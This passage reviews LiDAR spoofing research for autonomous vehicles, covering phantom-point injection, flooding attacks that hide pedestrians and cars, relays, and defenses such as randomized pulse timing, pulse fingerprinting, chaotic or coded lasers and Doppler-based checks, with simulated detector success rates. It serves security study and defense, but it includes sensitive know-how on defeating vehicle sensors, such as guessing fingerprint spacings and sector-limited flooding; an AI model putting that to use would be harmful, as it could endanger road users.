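|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | Bell curve around 1.6 µs, standard deviation 5 ns | 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 3,203 |
| L515 | Bell curve around 51 µs, standard deviation 25 ns | 7.5 m | 3.75 m | 321 |
| Horizon | Evenly spread from 4.0 to 4.3 µs | 26.0 m | 13 m | 19,182 |
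| OS1-32 | Evenly spread from 1.4 to 1.8 µs | 33.3 m | 17 m | 28 |
| Pixell | Evenly spread from 4.5 to 5.8 µs | 110.4 m | 56 m | Not reported |

The number of injected points is a poor measure of how well randomization works. The Horizon has a wider spread than the Helios but recorded six times as many fake points. Its range may explain part of this, because a sensor that measures out to 260 m has to accept light for about 1.7 µs after each pulse, which gives a stray pulse more time to arrive. The L515 has a range of only 9 m and needs to accept light for only about 60 ns.

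The 28 points on the OS1-32 are not evidence for randomization either, because this LiDAR works at 865 nm and the researchers had a 905 nm laser. Suitable lasers are usually easy to find, but they could not buy a strong enough one at 865 nm. They expect this protection to disappear if more LiDARs adopt the wavelength and the lasers become common. An unusual wavelength also protects a LiDAR only if a filter blocks other wavelengths. The L515 works at 860 nm but has no such filter, so the 905 nm laser affected it.

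The 19,182 points on the Horizon filled the scene with noise and made the rectangular outline of the laboratory disappear, so they are not a phantom of that size either. Of the seven LiDARs in this test, only the VLP-16 allowed chosen pattern injection. However, Sato and colleagues credit a concurrent project by Jin and colleagues with producing chosen shapes on a model outside the test, the RS-16.

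### Five nanoseconds are 0.75 metres

The two columns of spreads in the table differ by a factor of two. For the Helios, the conversion is

(3 × 10⁸ m/s × 5 × 10⁻⁹ s) / 2 = 0.75 m

The paper gives the same formula but prints 1.5 m, the result without dividing by two. Its value for the L515 has the same discrepancy, with 25 ns printed as 7.5 m instead of 3.75 m. Both values remain in the final conference version.

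The evenly spread intervals are off by the same factor. The OS1-32's interval varies over about 400 ns, so it differs from its average by up to 200 ns, or 30 m. The paper gives the maximum error as 57.7 m, which is about right for the distance between the earliest and latest possible points, but the simulation applies it in each direction, from −58 to +58 m.

The simulations are still valid for the distances the researchers used, but those distances are about twice as large as the real sensors would produce. So a result labelled "Helios" describes a LiDAR with about twice the Helios's randomization.

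### How often an object detector still reported a car

The researchers did not put a phantom car into a randomized LiDAR. They simulated one, using a scene from KITTI, a widely used collection of annotated road recordings. They placed a car ahead of the victim at 15 distances, from touching its front bumper to 14 m away, and moved the LiDAR points onto the car's surface. Then they displaced every point according to an error model:

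x′ = x + (δ_rand + δ_inner + δ_inter) × g(x)

The attacker wants the point at x, but it ends up at x′, and g(x) is the unit vector from the LiDAR toward x. All three errors therefore move the point along its beam. The first, δ_rand, comes from timing randomization and is drawn separately for each point from a normal or uniform distribution, depending on the LiDAR. The other two are the spoofer's inaccuracies, measured on the VLP-16. δ_inner (about 10 cm) varies from point to point, while δ_inter (about 35 cm) shifts the whole phantom together.

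The model favors the attacker by assuming that every point of the car gets through and that each one has, in effect, the error of a single interval, as if the attacker could resynchronize after every pulse. It also treats the points as independent, which is not accurate for every sensor. The OS1-32 fires 32 lasers at once, so a phantom on that sensor would break into vertical slices, with all the points in each slice shifted by the same amount.

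The researchers tested the displaced points on five object detector designs. PointPillars, SECOND and Part-A2 divide space into cells and summarize the points in each, 3DSSD processes the points directly, and PV-RCNN combines the two approaches. All five were trained on KITTI. The researchers also tested PointPillars trained on four other datasets: Lyft, nuScenes, Waymo and the one used for Baidu's Apollo. They counted an attack as successful if any detected object overlapped the phantom's intended position at all.

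Without randomization, the phantom succeeded in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the design. With it, the average success rate over the five levels of randomization fell to 16% for 3DSSD, 21% for PV-RCNN, 23% for Part-A2, 30% for PointPillars and 34% for SECOND. The next table shows how the success rate changed with the size of the error. Its second column averages the five designs trained on KITTI, and the remaining columns show PointPillars trained on different data.

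| Simulated error (sensor it was meant to represent) | Five designs, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization (VLP-16) | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Standard deviation 1.5 m (Helios) | 26% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| Standard deviation 7.5 m (L515) | 9% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 45 m either way (Horizon) | 28% | 39% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
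| Up to 58 m either way (OS1-32) | 31% | 47% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Up to 191 m either way (Pixell) | 30% | 60% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |
| Average with randomization | 25% | 30% | 90% | 100% | 16% | 10% |

The detector's training data made a bigger difference than its design. The version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes detected the phantom every time at every level of randomization, whereas the Apollo version detected it 10% of the time on average. A LiDAR manufacturer that adds randomization therefore can't promise much protection against phantoms without knowing which detector the vehicle will use.

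Switching to the Apollo version would have a drawback. In tests by Sato and colleagues, the versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes were the easiest to fool with phantoms but the hardest to hide real cars from. The researchers suspect that the datasets strike different balances between missing real cars and reporting false ones. A detector that recognizes a mostly hidden car from a few points will also mistake a few fake points for a car.

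These percentages come from one road scene at different distances, so they don't show how results vary between roads. Four of the five PointPillars versions were working on data from outside their training set, which may have made them more or less likely to report a phantom than they would be on their own vehicles. The 100% for nuScenes in particular would be easier to interpret with a control measuring how often that version reports a car in random noise that never had the shape of one.

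### Why scattered points can still look like a car

According to Sun and colleagues, a close car returns about 2,000 points. If each point moves by up to 45 m in either direction, about 4% still fall within a stretch of road 4 m long, roughly the length of a car. That leaves around 90 points where the attacker wanted them, and earlier phantoms fooled detectors with a similar number.

Detectors have to respond to so few points because a real car behind a van, or far down the road, may return only a few dozen, and ignoring it would be dangerous. Sato and colleagues removed points at random from an otherwise perfect phantom and found that the Lyft and nuScenes versions still detected a car with only 10 points left. Randomization would have to clear almost all the phantom points from the area to prevent these detections.

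But the number of surviving points cannot be the whole explanation. An error with a standard deviation of 7.5 m leaves about 20% of the points, or some 400, within the same 4 m, yet it was the most effective of the five levels. PointPillars trained on KITTI never detected the phantom at that level, but detected it in 60% of cases when the error reached 191 m.

One possible reason is that a moderate error produces a dense smear that resembles no vehicle, whereas a very large error leaves a few sparse points that could belong to a partly hidden car. Another result in the study gives this some support. Reducing the scattered phantom to 100 points, to imitate the effect of pulse fingerprinting, raised success from 21 to 41% for PV-RCNN and from 30 to 38% for PointPillars. Success fell for SECOND and Part-A2, so the explanation does not fit every design. The lenient definition of success may also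 contribute, since points spread along a long stretch of road give a detector more chances to report something that happens to touch the right spot.

### How much randomness is enough?

Sato and colleagues recommend making the randomization as large as possible, with a standard deviation of at least 0.75. They give no unit, but metres seem most likely because the Helios's 5 ns correctly converts to 0.75 m. If the unit were microseconds, none of the five randomized sensors in the study would meet the recommendation.

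If the unit is metres, the recommended minimum of 0.75 m is half the smallest error in the simulations, 1.5 m. At 1.5 m, the phantom still succeeded in 54% of cases against SECOND and 48% against the Apollo version. With a standard deviation of 1.5 m, about half the points stay within a metre of where the attacker wants them. At 0.75 m, about 80% do, which makes the phantom's shape considerably clearer. So both the Helios and any LiDAR that only just meets the recommendation would probably do worse than the "Helios" row suggests.

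Increasing the random distance error beyond 7.5 m is not clearly better. For the Apollo version, going from 1.5 to 7.5 m reduced the attack's success rate from 48% to zero, and larger errors kept it at 1% or less. For the designs trained on KITTI, the average success rate was lowest at 7.5 m, then rose to around 30% as the error grew. On these figures, 7.5 m is a better target than 0.75 m. With the correct conversion, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 50 ns, twice the L515's.

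That much variation should fit into the schedule of an ordinary LiDAR. The Helios has a range of 150 m, so it needs to accept light for 1,000 ns after each pulse, and it fires about every 1,630 ns. This leaves around 600 ns to spare, and times drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 ns are seldom more than 150 ns from the average. Sato and colleagues judge that timing randomization doesn't reduce range, poses no risk to eyes and adds little delay, and they strongly recommend it for future LiDARs.

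Widely spread intervals can still be predictable. The researchers sorted the measured intervals by length before fitting a curve to them, so a LiDAR that repeated a fixed list of uneven intervals would produce the same curve. An attacker who recorded that list could synchronize with the LiDAR as easily as with a VLP-16. Ruling this out would require examining the order of the intervals over a long recording, or having the manufacturer disclose how it generates them. Sensors designed only to avoid interference don't need a generator that withstands deliberate prediction.

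### Breaking a phantom is not the same as detecting an attack

Timing randomization raises no alarm, because the LiDAR treats the fake points like any others and reports them at the wrong distances. If the detector ignores them, the vehicle drives on with no record of an attack, and the attacker can keep trying. If the detector finds a car among them, the vehicle brakes as it would for a real one.

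The scatter could still be evidence of an attack. Neighbouring beams usually measure similar distances on a real surface, but in a broken phantom the distances may differ by many metres. Sato and colleagues suggest detecting this disorder by measuring entropy, or how random the points are, and think it should not be hard to detect. They proposed this for attacks that flood the sensor to hide objects, and they did not test it. Rain, snow and foliage also scatter points, so the check would have to distinguish them from an attack. It would also work best where the randomization is large. On a Helios, where errors are typically 0.75 m, a broken phantom might look like a bush.

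Such a check could mark a region as suspicious but could not repair the data there. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* notes that points from a jamming attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* states that software cannot restore a real echo once an attack pulse has replaced it.

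Random timing might also provide a silent probe without any loss of sensing. The Horizon may fire up to 150 ns later than its average. In about a third of cases it fires more than 53 ns late, so a fake pulse for the phantom at 8 m arrives before the LiDAR has fired. LiDARs normally ignore light at that point, but one that kept its receiver on could treat such a pulse as foreign. An attack with 200 pulses per frame would produce more than 60 of these early arrivals. The same check would catch nothing on the Helios, where a delay of 53 ns is over ten standard deviations from the average. These figures are calculated from the measured intervals, and nobody appears to have built such a check.

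### What newer work adds

The newest LiDAR in the nine-sensor study dates from 2021, and the five detector designs date from 2018 to 2020. Later papers have mostly repeated the conclusion about phantoms without testing it again. When Sato and colleagues attacked moving vehicles in 2025, they tested injection only on the VLP-32c, which has a fixed scan pattern. They described this as a worst case that applies to vehicles still carrying older sensors.

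They did attack a randomized LiDAR in the same study, but to hide an object. By flooding a Horizon on a car travelling at 60 km/h, they made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m away. Random timing may make it hard to stop a vehicle with a phantom, but it offers little protection against this kind of flooding.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects moving shapes to disrupt SLAM, the software a robot or vehicle uses to map its surroundings and locate itself. The attack requires a known scan pattern. The paper calls LiDARs with randomized pulses an effective defense against injected points and predicts that its own method will be less effective against these LiDARs. It suggests relays for future attacks instead.

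## Can the LiDAR recognize its own pulses by a pattern?

Random timing hides when a pulse leaves the LiDAR, but the pulse still looks like any other. Pulse fingerprinting gives each pulse a pattern, and the receiver rejects echoes without it. An attacker who has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse arrives must guess the pattern, so the protection depends on the number of possible patterns, which is small in commercial LiDARs that use fingerprinting.

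In 2017, Shin and colleagues found no automotive LiDAR whose specification listed a random pulse pattern. By 2024, at least three models on the market used fingerprinting: the Hesai XT32, the Hesai AT128 and the Livox Mid-360.

### How the receiver checks a pair of pulses

Manufacturers do not publish how their fingerprints work, so researchers have inferred it from recordings of the light. Sato and colleagues saw that the XT32 fires two pulses in quick succession for every distance it measures, and concluded that the fingerprint is probably the spacing between them. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress paper by Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues, examined all three models and described the check in more detail. For each measurement, the LiDAR picks a new random spacing between a minimum and a maximum. It accepts two incoming pulses as an echo only if their spacing matches, within a tolerance that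 allows for imperfect electronics. In the paper's example, the LiDAR sends two pulses 400 ns apart and, with a tolerance 40 ns wide, accepts any pair 380 to 420 ns apart.

The speed of light makes the spacing between pulses hard to copy when the attacker wants a phantom nearer than the spoofer. With the spoofer at 12 m and the phantom at 8 m, each fake pulse has to leave 27 ns before the pulse it imitates reaches the spoofer. This applies to both pulses in the pair, so the attacker has to choose a spacing before seeing the real one.

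A wide tolerance weakens this limit. Suppose the attacker predicts the first pulse correctly and copies the second when it arrives. The copy is late by 2(s − l)/c, where s is the distance to the spoofer and l the distance to the phantom. With a receiver that accepts an error of 20 ns, the pair passes if the phantom is no more than 3 m in front of the spoofer. The phantom at 8 m would fail by only 7 ns.

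How much the attacker has to guess depends on how the LiDAR chooses its patterns.

| Pattern | How an attacker can match it | Phantom nearer than the spoofer | Phantom beyond the spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time | Record it once | Possible | Possible |
| Drawn from a small set | Guess, and succeed some of the time | Possible with some points missing | Possible by relay |
| Secret, long and new for each measurement | Copy it after it arrives | Practically ruled out | Possible by relay |

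Two neighbouring LiDARs can distinguish their own pulses if each uses a different fixed pattern. But a fixed pattern doesn't stop an attacker who has bought the same model or recorded its light. The commercial sensors belong in the middle row because they change the spacing between pulses every time, but with a tolerance so wide that many spacings count as the same.

Hayakawa and colleagues found that the spacing on the XT32 varies over a range about five times as wide as the estimated tolerance. The sensor therefore has roughly five distinguishable patterns, and a well-chosen guess should pass about a fifth of the time. On the Mid-360, the tolerance covers more than four-fifths of the range, so one guess would nearly always pass. The researchers could not determine these values for the AT128.

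### The Hesai XT32 and the last hundred points

In their 2023 study, Sato and colleagues fired at the XT32 at random moments, as they had with the sensors that use random timing. They injected at most 113 fake points, about 2% of the measurements in the sector they attacked, compared with 6,523 on the VLP-16.

Cutting a phantom from thousands of points to about a hundred, roughly as the XT32 did, gave little protection in simulation. The researchers randomly deleted points from their simulated phantom car until only 200, 100, 50 or 10 remained, then ran the same object detectors on the result. At 100 points, the attack's success rate fell by only 3% on average. Protection became substantial only near 10 points, and the Lyft and nuScenes versions of PointPillars lacked it even then.

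The simulation favors the attacker more than the laser test did in one respect, because its 100 points all lay exactly on the surface of a car, while the 113 real points came from random firing and landed at random distances. The researchers left out the spoofer's timing errors to isolate the effect of thinning. They justified this by assuming that an attacker would send pairs with the most likely spacing, so a random subset of the planned shape should survive.

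If the attacker can do that, however, 100 points may be too few. If a fifth of the guesses pass, about 400 of a close car's 2,000 points remain, all in the right places. This assumes the first pulse of each pair is predictable, which is plausible for the XT32 because the study does not list it among the sensors with random timing. Nobody appears to have tried to inject a planned shape into a fingerprinted LiDAR, so neither figure has been measured.

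In the same study, fingerprinting worked much better against attacks that hide real objects than against those that create phantoms. With the XT32's protection, the success rate of hiding fell by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16. In a driving simulator, a car with the XT32 never hit the vehicle in front in 70 trials under attack, while a car with the VLP-16 crashed every time if the attack began at least 18 m away. Fingerprinting helps less against phantoms because detectors will report a car from few points. An attacker who can corrupt only a hundred points may still create a phantom in an empty lane, but can't remove most of a real car.

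### Matching the spacing by chance

The pattern did not protect against hiding attacks for long. Sato and colleagues had already noticed that random pulses sometimes have the right spacing by chance, and this happens more often the more densely an attacker fires. With a dense enough stream, the receiver can find a matching pair in almost every measurement. Heat had prevented this, because a laser that fires so fast overheats and becomes too weak to outshine the real echo.

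Hayakawa and colleagues got around the limit by firing only while the LiDAR scanned the part of the scene they wanted to attack, which gave the laser time to cool. Within a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, their attack removed at least 96% of the points on the XT32 and AT128, while ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% on either. Ordinary flooding was enough to remove all the points in the sector on the Mid-360 because of its wide tolerance. Outdoors, the attack hid a car parked 12 m from an XT32 from Apollo's detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds. A year later, Sato and colleagues reported that the method also worked against a moving vehicle, with a 100% success rate until the car was 40 m away.

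These results are indirect evidence about phantoms. A dense stream of pulses gets past the check, but the attacker does not choose which two pulses the receiver pairs up, so the resulting points land at uncontrolled distances. They scatter like the points on a LiDAR with random timing, and some detectors may still detect a car among them. The experiments do show that a code with a handful of distinguishable spacings cannot authenticate a pulse. Hayakawa and colleagues conclude that a check on spacing alone will always fail if the attacker can fire fast enough, and they recommend adding other features, such as the brightness and width of the pulses.

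### Patterns in brightness

Marking a pulse by its brightness was proposed before that recommendation. In 2018, Matsumura, Sugawara and Sakiyama suggested taking the pattern from a chip that runs AES, a standard encryption method. As it runs, the chip leaks small signals that depend on the secret key, for instance through its power consumption. Engineers call this a side channel and usually try to suppress it. The proposed LiDAR uses the leaked signal to vary the laser's brightness, so the light carries a pattern that an attacker without the key cannot reproduce.

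Pham and Xiong (2020), in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, report the inventors' claim that an attacker could make an object appear at most 30 cm closer than it is. By the round-trip formula, 30 cm corresponds to 2 ns, a tenth of the error that the receiver in the earlier example accepts. Pham and Xiong praise the idea as cheap to implement and suggest testing it against the phantoms that Cao and colleagues calculated for Apollo.

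A LiDAR doesn't need a cipher to generate unpredictable patterns, though it can use one. As with PyCRA's random silences, no other device needs the pattern, so the sensor can draw one at random, keep it in memory for a microsecond or two and compare the echo with it.

The harder problem is that reflection may distort the pattern. Hu and colleagues object that an echo's brightness depends on the material, size and roughness of the object that reflected it. They think these distortions are complicated enough that the LiDAR may no longer recognize a pattern in brightness, but they did not test this on the AES design. The objection is strong if the receiver checks for a particular absolute brightness, since a black tyre and a white van return very different amounts of light. It should also apply to fine ripples within a single pulse, because a sloping surface returns light from the near side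 of the beam's spot slightly before light from the far side, which smears out quick variations.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) largely avoids the problem by comparing two pulses with each other. For each measurement k, the LiDAR chooses both a random spacing Δt and a random ratio r between the brightness of the first pulse and that of the second, for example 5:3 or 4:5. It accepts a received pair only if

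|Δt_received − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r_received − r_k| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and strike the same spot within a few hundred nanoseconds. A surface that returns a thousandth of the first pulse also returns a thousandth of the second, so the loss cancels out of the ratio. This works as long as the receiver responds in proportion to the light. A reflective road sign at close range could overload it and flatten both pulses to the same height.

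The design needed new hardware in both the transmitter and the receiver. Ordinary laser drivers cannot change the brightness from one pulse to the next within microseconds, so the researchers built one that varies how long a capacitor charges before each shot. Receivers normally measure brightness with a converter that runs all the time and uses a lot of power, although useful light arrives less than 1% of the time. Their chip records only three samples around each peak, which cuts the converter's power consumption by 99%.

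The researchers tested security by flooding the prototype with laser pulses while it scanned a pedestrian 40 m away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint, but 73% succeeded with it and the pedestrian stayed visible. The check did not run on the chip. To imitate sending two pulses in a single shot, the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the brightness check to the saved data. They worked indoors and tested only one attack, which was meant to hide an object. An attacker who also varied the flood's brightness at random would sometimes match the ratio. The experiment shows that a brightness ratio can separate real echoes from a flood, but it did not measure how many points of a planned phantom would pass the check.

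### What a longer pattern costs in range

The obvious way to make a fingerprint harder to guess is to add more pulses. The difficulty is eye safety, which limits how much laser energy a LiDAR may send out in a given time. If N pulses have to share the energy of one, each gets 1/N of it. The echo from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so the greatest distance at which the receiver can still detect a pulse is proportional to the square root of the pulse's power. This gives

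range with N pulses ≈ range with one pulse / √N

Sato and colleagues use this rule to explain why manufacturers can't simply lengthen their codes. They consider fingerprinting's drawbacks for range and eye safety serious.

The next table combines the rule with the XT32's five or so distinguishable spacings. Each additional pulse adds another spacing to guess, which multiplies the number of patterns by about five. The last column shows how many points of a 2,000-point phantom would survive if the attacker predicted the firing times and guessed the patterns. The values are calculated assuming equally strong pulses.

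| Pulses per measurement | Range | Range of a sensor that reaches 200 m with one pulse | Patterns | Phantom points that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 m | 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 71% | 141 m | 5 | 400 |
| 3 | 58% | 115 m | 25 | 80 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 m | 125 | 16 |
| 5 | 45% | 89 m | 625 | 3 |

Protection became strong only near 10 points, so a LiDAR built this way would need four or five pulses and would lose at least half its range. Few manufacturers would accept that to protect against an attack their customers may never face.

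Tightening the tolerance seems to have much less of a downside, since it would not reduce the range any further. Narrowing it by a factor of 20 would give a two-pulse sensor about a hundred distinguishable spacings instead of five, and leave about 20 phantom points. An attacker who floods the sensor would also have to fire pulses 20 times as densely. The timing precision seems achievable, since the experimental chip resolves distances to 1 cm, which corresponds to less than 0.1 ns. However, faint echoes are harder to time than bright ones, so too tight a tolerance would make the LiDAR reject some of its own echoes. Manufacturers presumably set the commercial tolerances to deal with interference, for which a loose check is good enough.

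Varying the brightness also adds patterns without adding pulses, but it shortens the range, because the receiver has to detect both pulses and the weaker one determines the range. By the same square-root rule, a pulse with 60% of full power reaches 77% as far as one with full power, and a pulse with 10%, the lowest setting of the new laser driver, reaches only 32% as far.

### Codes of hundreds of pulses

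Some experimental LiDARs use far longer patterns, which seems impossible under the 1/√N rule. They manage it because the receiver does not need to detect each pulse separately. It keeps a copy of the transmitted signal s, shifts it along the received signal r and calculates how well the two agree at each delay τ:

C(τ) = Σ s(t) × r(t + τ)

The sum peaks where τ equals the time of flight. It adds up the energy of all N pulses, while their random noise grows only as √N. If the noise comes mainly from the receiver, the range is divided by the fourth root of N. The LiDAR keeps 71% of its range with four pulses, instead of 50%, and 32% with a hundred, instead of 10%.

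*Identity-enabled CDMA LiDAR for massively parallel ranging with a single-element receiver* (2024) applies this method to several laser beams at once. It uses code-division multiple access, a technique from mobile telephony in which many users share a channel and each has their own code. The codes are Gold sequences, long strings of ones and zeros chosen because they hardly resemble one another, so a single detector can tell which beam an echo belongs to. For security, a code's length matters less than its secrecy. Gold sequences follow published rules, and an attacker who has identified a beam's sequence can transmit it as well as the LiDAR can. A long fixed code therefore belongs in the same row of the earlier table as a short one.

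Fixed codes also have to be divided among the LiDARs that use them. *Dynamic, Decentralized Spatial Code Reuse for OCDMA LiDAR in Robot Swarms* (2026) deals with robots that must reuse a limited supply of codes without confusing their neighbours. It describes an alternative by Hwang and Lee, who replaced the list of codes with a truly random analog signal and tested a laboratory prototype. Two random signals seldom resemble each other, so nobody has to assign them, and there is no list for an attacker to obtain.

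A semiconductor laser can also generate the randomness itself, because it can start to flicker chaotically when some of its own light returns to it after a delay. *Mid-infrared laser chaos lidar* (2025) traces the use of this effect for ranging to Lin and Liu in 2004, and credits the irregular pulse trains with strong immunity to interference and jamming. *Polarization-Multiplexed Chaotic LiDAR Based on a VCSEL with Delayed Orthogonal Feedback* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a cheap type of laser. The system measured distance to within centimetres and kept working when the researchers shone a second laser, at 850 nm, into the detector. An attacker who records the signal and sends it back would be a harder test. Still, these designs come closest to a secret pattern that is new for every measurement, and they show that the idea does not depend on exotic parts. They have not yet been shown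 to match the range and scanning speed of a vehicle's LiDAR.

### Could a different wavelength pay for longer codes?

Sato and colleagues suggest two directions for future work: complex codes that need few pulses, and a wavelength to which the eye is less sensitive, such as 1550 nm. The eye focuses light at 905 nm, the usual LiDAR wavelength, onto the retina. At 1550 nm, water in the front of the eye absorbs most of the light before it reaches the retina, so a LiDAR may safely emit more. Four pulses at full strength need four times the energy of one. If the eye-safety limit at 1550 nm allows that much, the loss of range in the table disappears.

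A 1550 nm sensor would have to supply the extra energy and get rid of the heat. It would also need more expensive detectors, because the silicon in ordinary ones does not respond at 1550 nm. The wavelength itself would not protect the sensor, since telecommunications uses many lasers close to 1550 nm. The study does not show whether existing 1550 nm LiDARs resist spoofing any better, because the researchers could not include one for reasons of budget and supply. A manufacturer might well use the extra energy for range instead of a longer code.

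### Copying the pattern after it arrives

None of these improvements stops a relay attack, because the attacker can send the pattern back without knowing it. Hayakawa and colleagues note that relaying should in theory work against every LiDAR, though it can still only create phantoms farther from the LiDAR than the spoofer is.

A brightness code would at least defeat a simple relay, in which the spoofer fires its laser at a fixed strength each time it detects a pulse. Such a relay returns a pair of pulses with a 5:3 brightness ratio as 1:1, and the receiver rejects it. A relay that also reproduces the brightness would pass, so *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* says that relays require an additional defense.

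Relays are also more effective against flash LiDARs than against rotating ones, because each flash covers a wide area and the spoofer's detector can easily pick it up. When Sato and colleagues relayed the light of one flash LiDAR, the Leddar Pixell, an entire row of its measurements shifted to a much greater distance. Even a perfect fingerprint would not have prevented this, because the relayed light would have carried the right pattern.

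Quantum physics may offer a way to recognize copied pulses, because measuring very faint light disturbs it and prevents an attacker from copying it exactly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum secured LiDAR with Gaussian modulated coherent states*, propose a LiDAR that randomly varies such light and checks the echo for excess noise. In their simulations, it detected copying with high probability and few false alarms. *Spoofing resilience for simple-detection quantum illumination LIDAR* (2025) develops a theory for a related design and identifies conditions in which spoofing would succeed without showing up in the usual error analysis. Both studies are theoretical, and a vehicle's LiDAR uses pulses bright enough for an attacker to measure and copy with very little relative error. A relay that delayed the light without measuring it, for example in a coil of optical fibre, would also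 not add the noise on which the check relies.

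## Do the frequency and brightness of a pulse reveal who sent it?

A relay can copy the pattern of a LiDAR's pulses, but it normally sends the copy with its own laser, whose light has a slightly different frequency from a real echo and is usually far brighter. A LiDAR can easily measure brightness, but an attacker can easily adjust it. Frequency is harder to fake, but the pulsed LiDARs on most vehicles cannot measure it.

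### One journey instead of two

When a car drives toward an object, the Doppler effect raises the frequency of the light between them, just as it raises the pitch of an approaching siren. An echo goes through this twice. The object receives the LiDAR's light at a slightly higher frequency and reflects it, and the moving LiDAR then meets the reflected waves at a higher frequency still. For a closing speed v and a wavelength λ, the total shift is

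Δf ≈ 2v / λ

Light from a spoofer travels only one way, to the sensor, so its Doppler shift is v/λ, where v is the speed at which the two approach each other and λ is the wavelength. A real echo travels to the object and back, so its shift is twice as large. For a 905 nm sensor moving at 20 m/s, the echo from a fixed object straight ahead shifts by about 44 MHz, and light from a fixed spoofer there shifts by about 22 MHz. Hu and colleagues propose using this factor of two to detect phantoms.

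The check examines the light's frequency shift, which would be wrong even if the attacker arranged the fake points in the exact shape of a car.

### Three attackers and what each can get past

The simplest attacker in the study stands at the roadside while the LiDAR moves past. If everything around the LiDAR is known to be stationary, it can calculate the expected frequency shift from its own speed and reject any pulse with a different shift.

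On a real road, the LiDAR would register the 22 MHz shift as an echo from a car moving away at 10 m/s, which is plausible. For moving traffic, Hu and colleagues therefore compare two estimates of an object's speed, one from the Doppler shift and one from the change in its position between measurements. The estimates agree for a real object. The table applies their formulas to an attacker almost straight ahead of the victim.

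| Victim | Attacker | Phantom | Closing speed from positions | Closing speed from Doppler shift | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | Parked | Stopped car | 20 m/s | 10 m/s | Yes |
| 20 m/s | Driving ahead at 20 m/s | Stopped car | 20 m/s | 0 | Yes |
| 20 m/s | Driving ahead at 20 m/s | Car keeping its distance | 0 | 0 | No |
| 20 m/s | Parked | Car driving ahead at 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | No |
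| Waiting at a light | Parked | Stopped car | 0 | 0 | No |

The last row describes one of the two situations that recur in research on phantoms, and the Doppler test does not help there. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply when the relative speed is close to zero.

The fourth row is an example of the second attacker, who coordinates the phantom's movement with their own. In a straight line, the phantom only has to approach at half the attacker's speed. A phantom car closing at 10 m/s from 20 m ahead would still make the victim brake.

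A second LiDAR on another vehicle travelling at a different speed can expose this attacker. A phantom movement that fits one vehicle's speed does not fit the other's, so the two vehicles can detect the phantom by exchanging their results over a secure radio link. In the study's calculations, this worked when one LiDAR travelled at 2 m/s and the other at 1, 3 or 4 m/s, but not when both travelled at 2 m/s. This is a serious restriction because cars in a steady stream of traffic move at nearly the same speed. The attacker also has to spoof both vehicles, because if only one records the phantom, the disagreement is suspicious even without a Doppler measurement.

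The third attacker can tune the laser's frequency to supply the missing part of the shift. Against k such lasers working together, Hu and colleagues require at least k + 1 LiDARs to hit the same object at the same instant, and they accept a point only if no LiDAR rejects it. It is hard to see how rotating sensors on separate cars could do this, since each would have to face the object at the right moment. False alarms would also add up. If each of three LiDARs wrongly rejected 5% of real points, independently of the others, together they would reject about 14%.

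### How closely must two lasers match?

A LiDAR's product specification gives only a nominal wavelength, but Hu and colleagues assume that even their simplest attacker can use it to transmit at exactly the LiDAR's frequency. *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption* (Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni, 2022) notes that the wavelengths of two diode lasers from the same batch can differ by more than 0.5 nm in either direction. At 1550 nm, that is a range of 125 GHz, several thousand times the Doppler shift.

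A LiDAR that can measure optical frequency would therefore easily detect an ordinary spoofer, because a laser off by 0.5 nm would imply an object moving at about 48 km/s. The factor of two matters only if the attacker has already matched the LiDAR's frequency to within about one part in ten million, and someone who can do that can probably add another 22 MHz. The first two attackers in the study are rather unlikely, since they have excellent control over their laser when they set it up but none afterwards.

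A relay that amplified the LiDAR's own light and sent it back would be harder to detect by frequency. Its signal would automatically have the right frequency, and the light would travel out to the relay and back, so a stationary relay would produce the full 44 MHz shift. Rezaei and colleagues dismiss such "mirroring" as too weak to overpower a real echo. Their objection applies less to phantoms than to attacks that hide objects, because a phantom in front of open sky has no echo to overpower.

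### Fifty measurements in 150 milliseconds

Neither speed estimate is exact, so Hu and colleagues compare averages. For n measurements of each speed, the basic version of their test calculates

t = |mean Doppler speed − mean speed from positions| / (S × √(2/n))

where S is the typical scatter of the measurements. A large t means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the system raises an alarm above a set threshold.

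Acceleration complicates this because it spreads the Doppler signal over several frequencies. In the paper's example, an object moving at 0.5 m/s and accelerating at 0.5 m/s² may appear to have two speeds, 0.5 and 1 m/s. The full version therefore compares speed and acceleration together, using Hotelling's T² test, which extends the t-test to several quantities.

All the detection figures come from simulation. The researchers modelled highway, ramp and city driving at 33, 20 and 11 m/s, and assumed that the attacker replaced between 10% and 100% of the measurements. They calculated that detecting 90% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate would take 50 measurements in the worst case. A 16-laser LiDAR turning 20 times a second could collect these in 150 ms, whereas autonomous vehicles take 830 ms to react on average. With 40% of the measurements spoofed and less noise, the F1 score, which combines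 missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.923 to 0.97.

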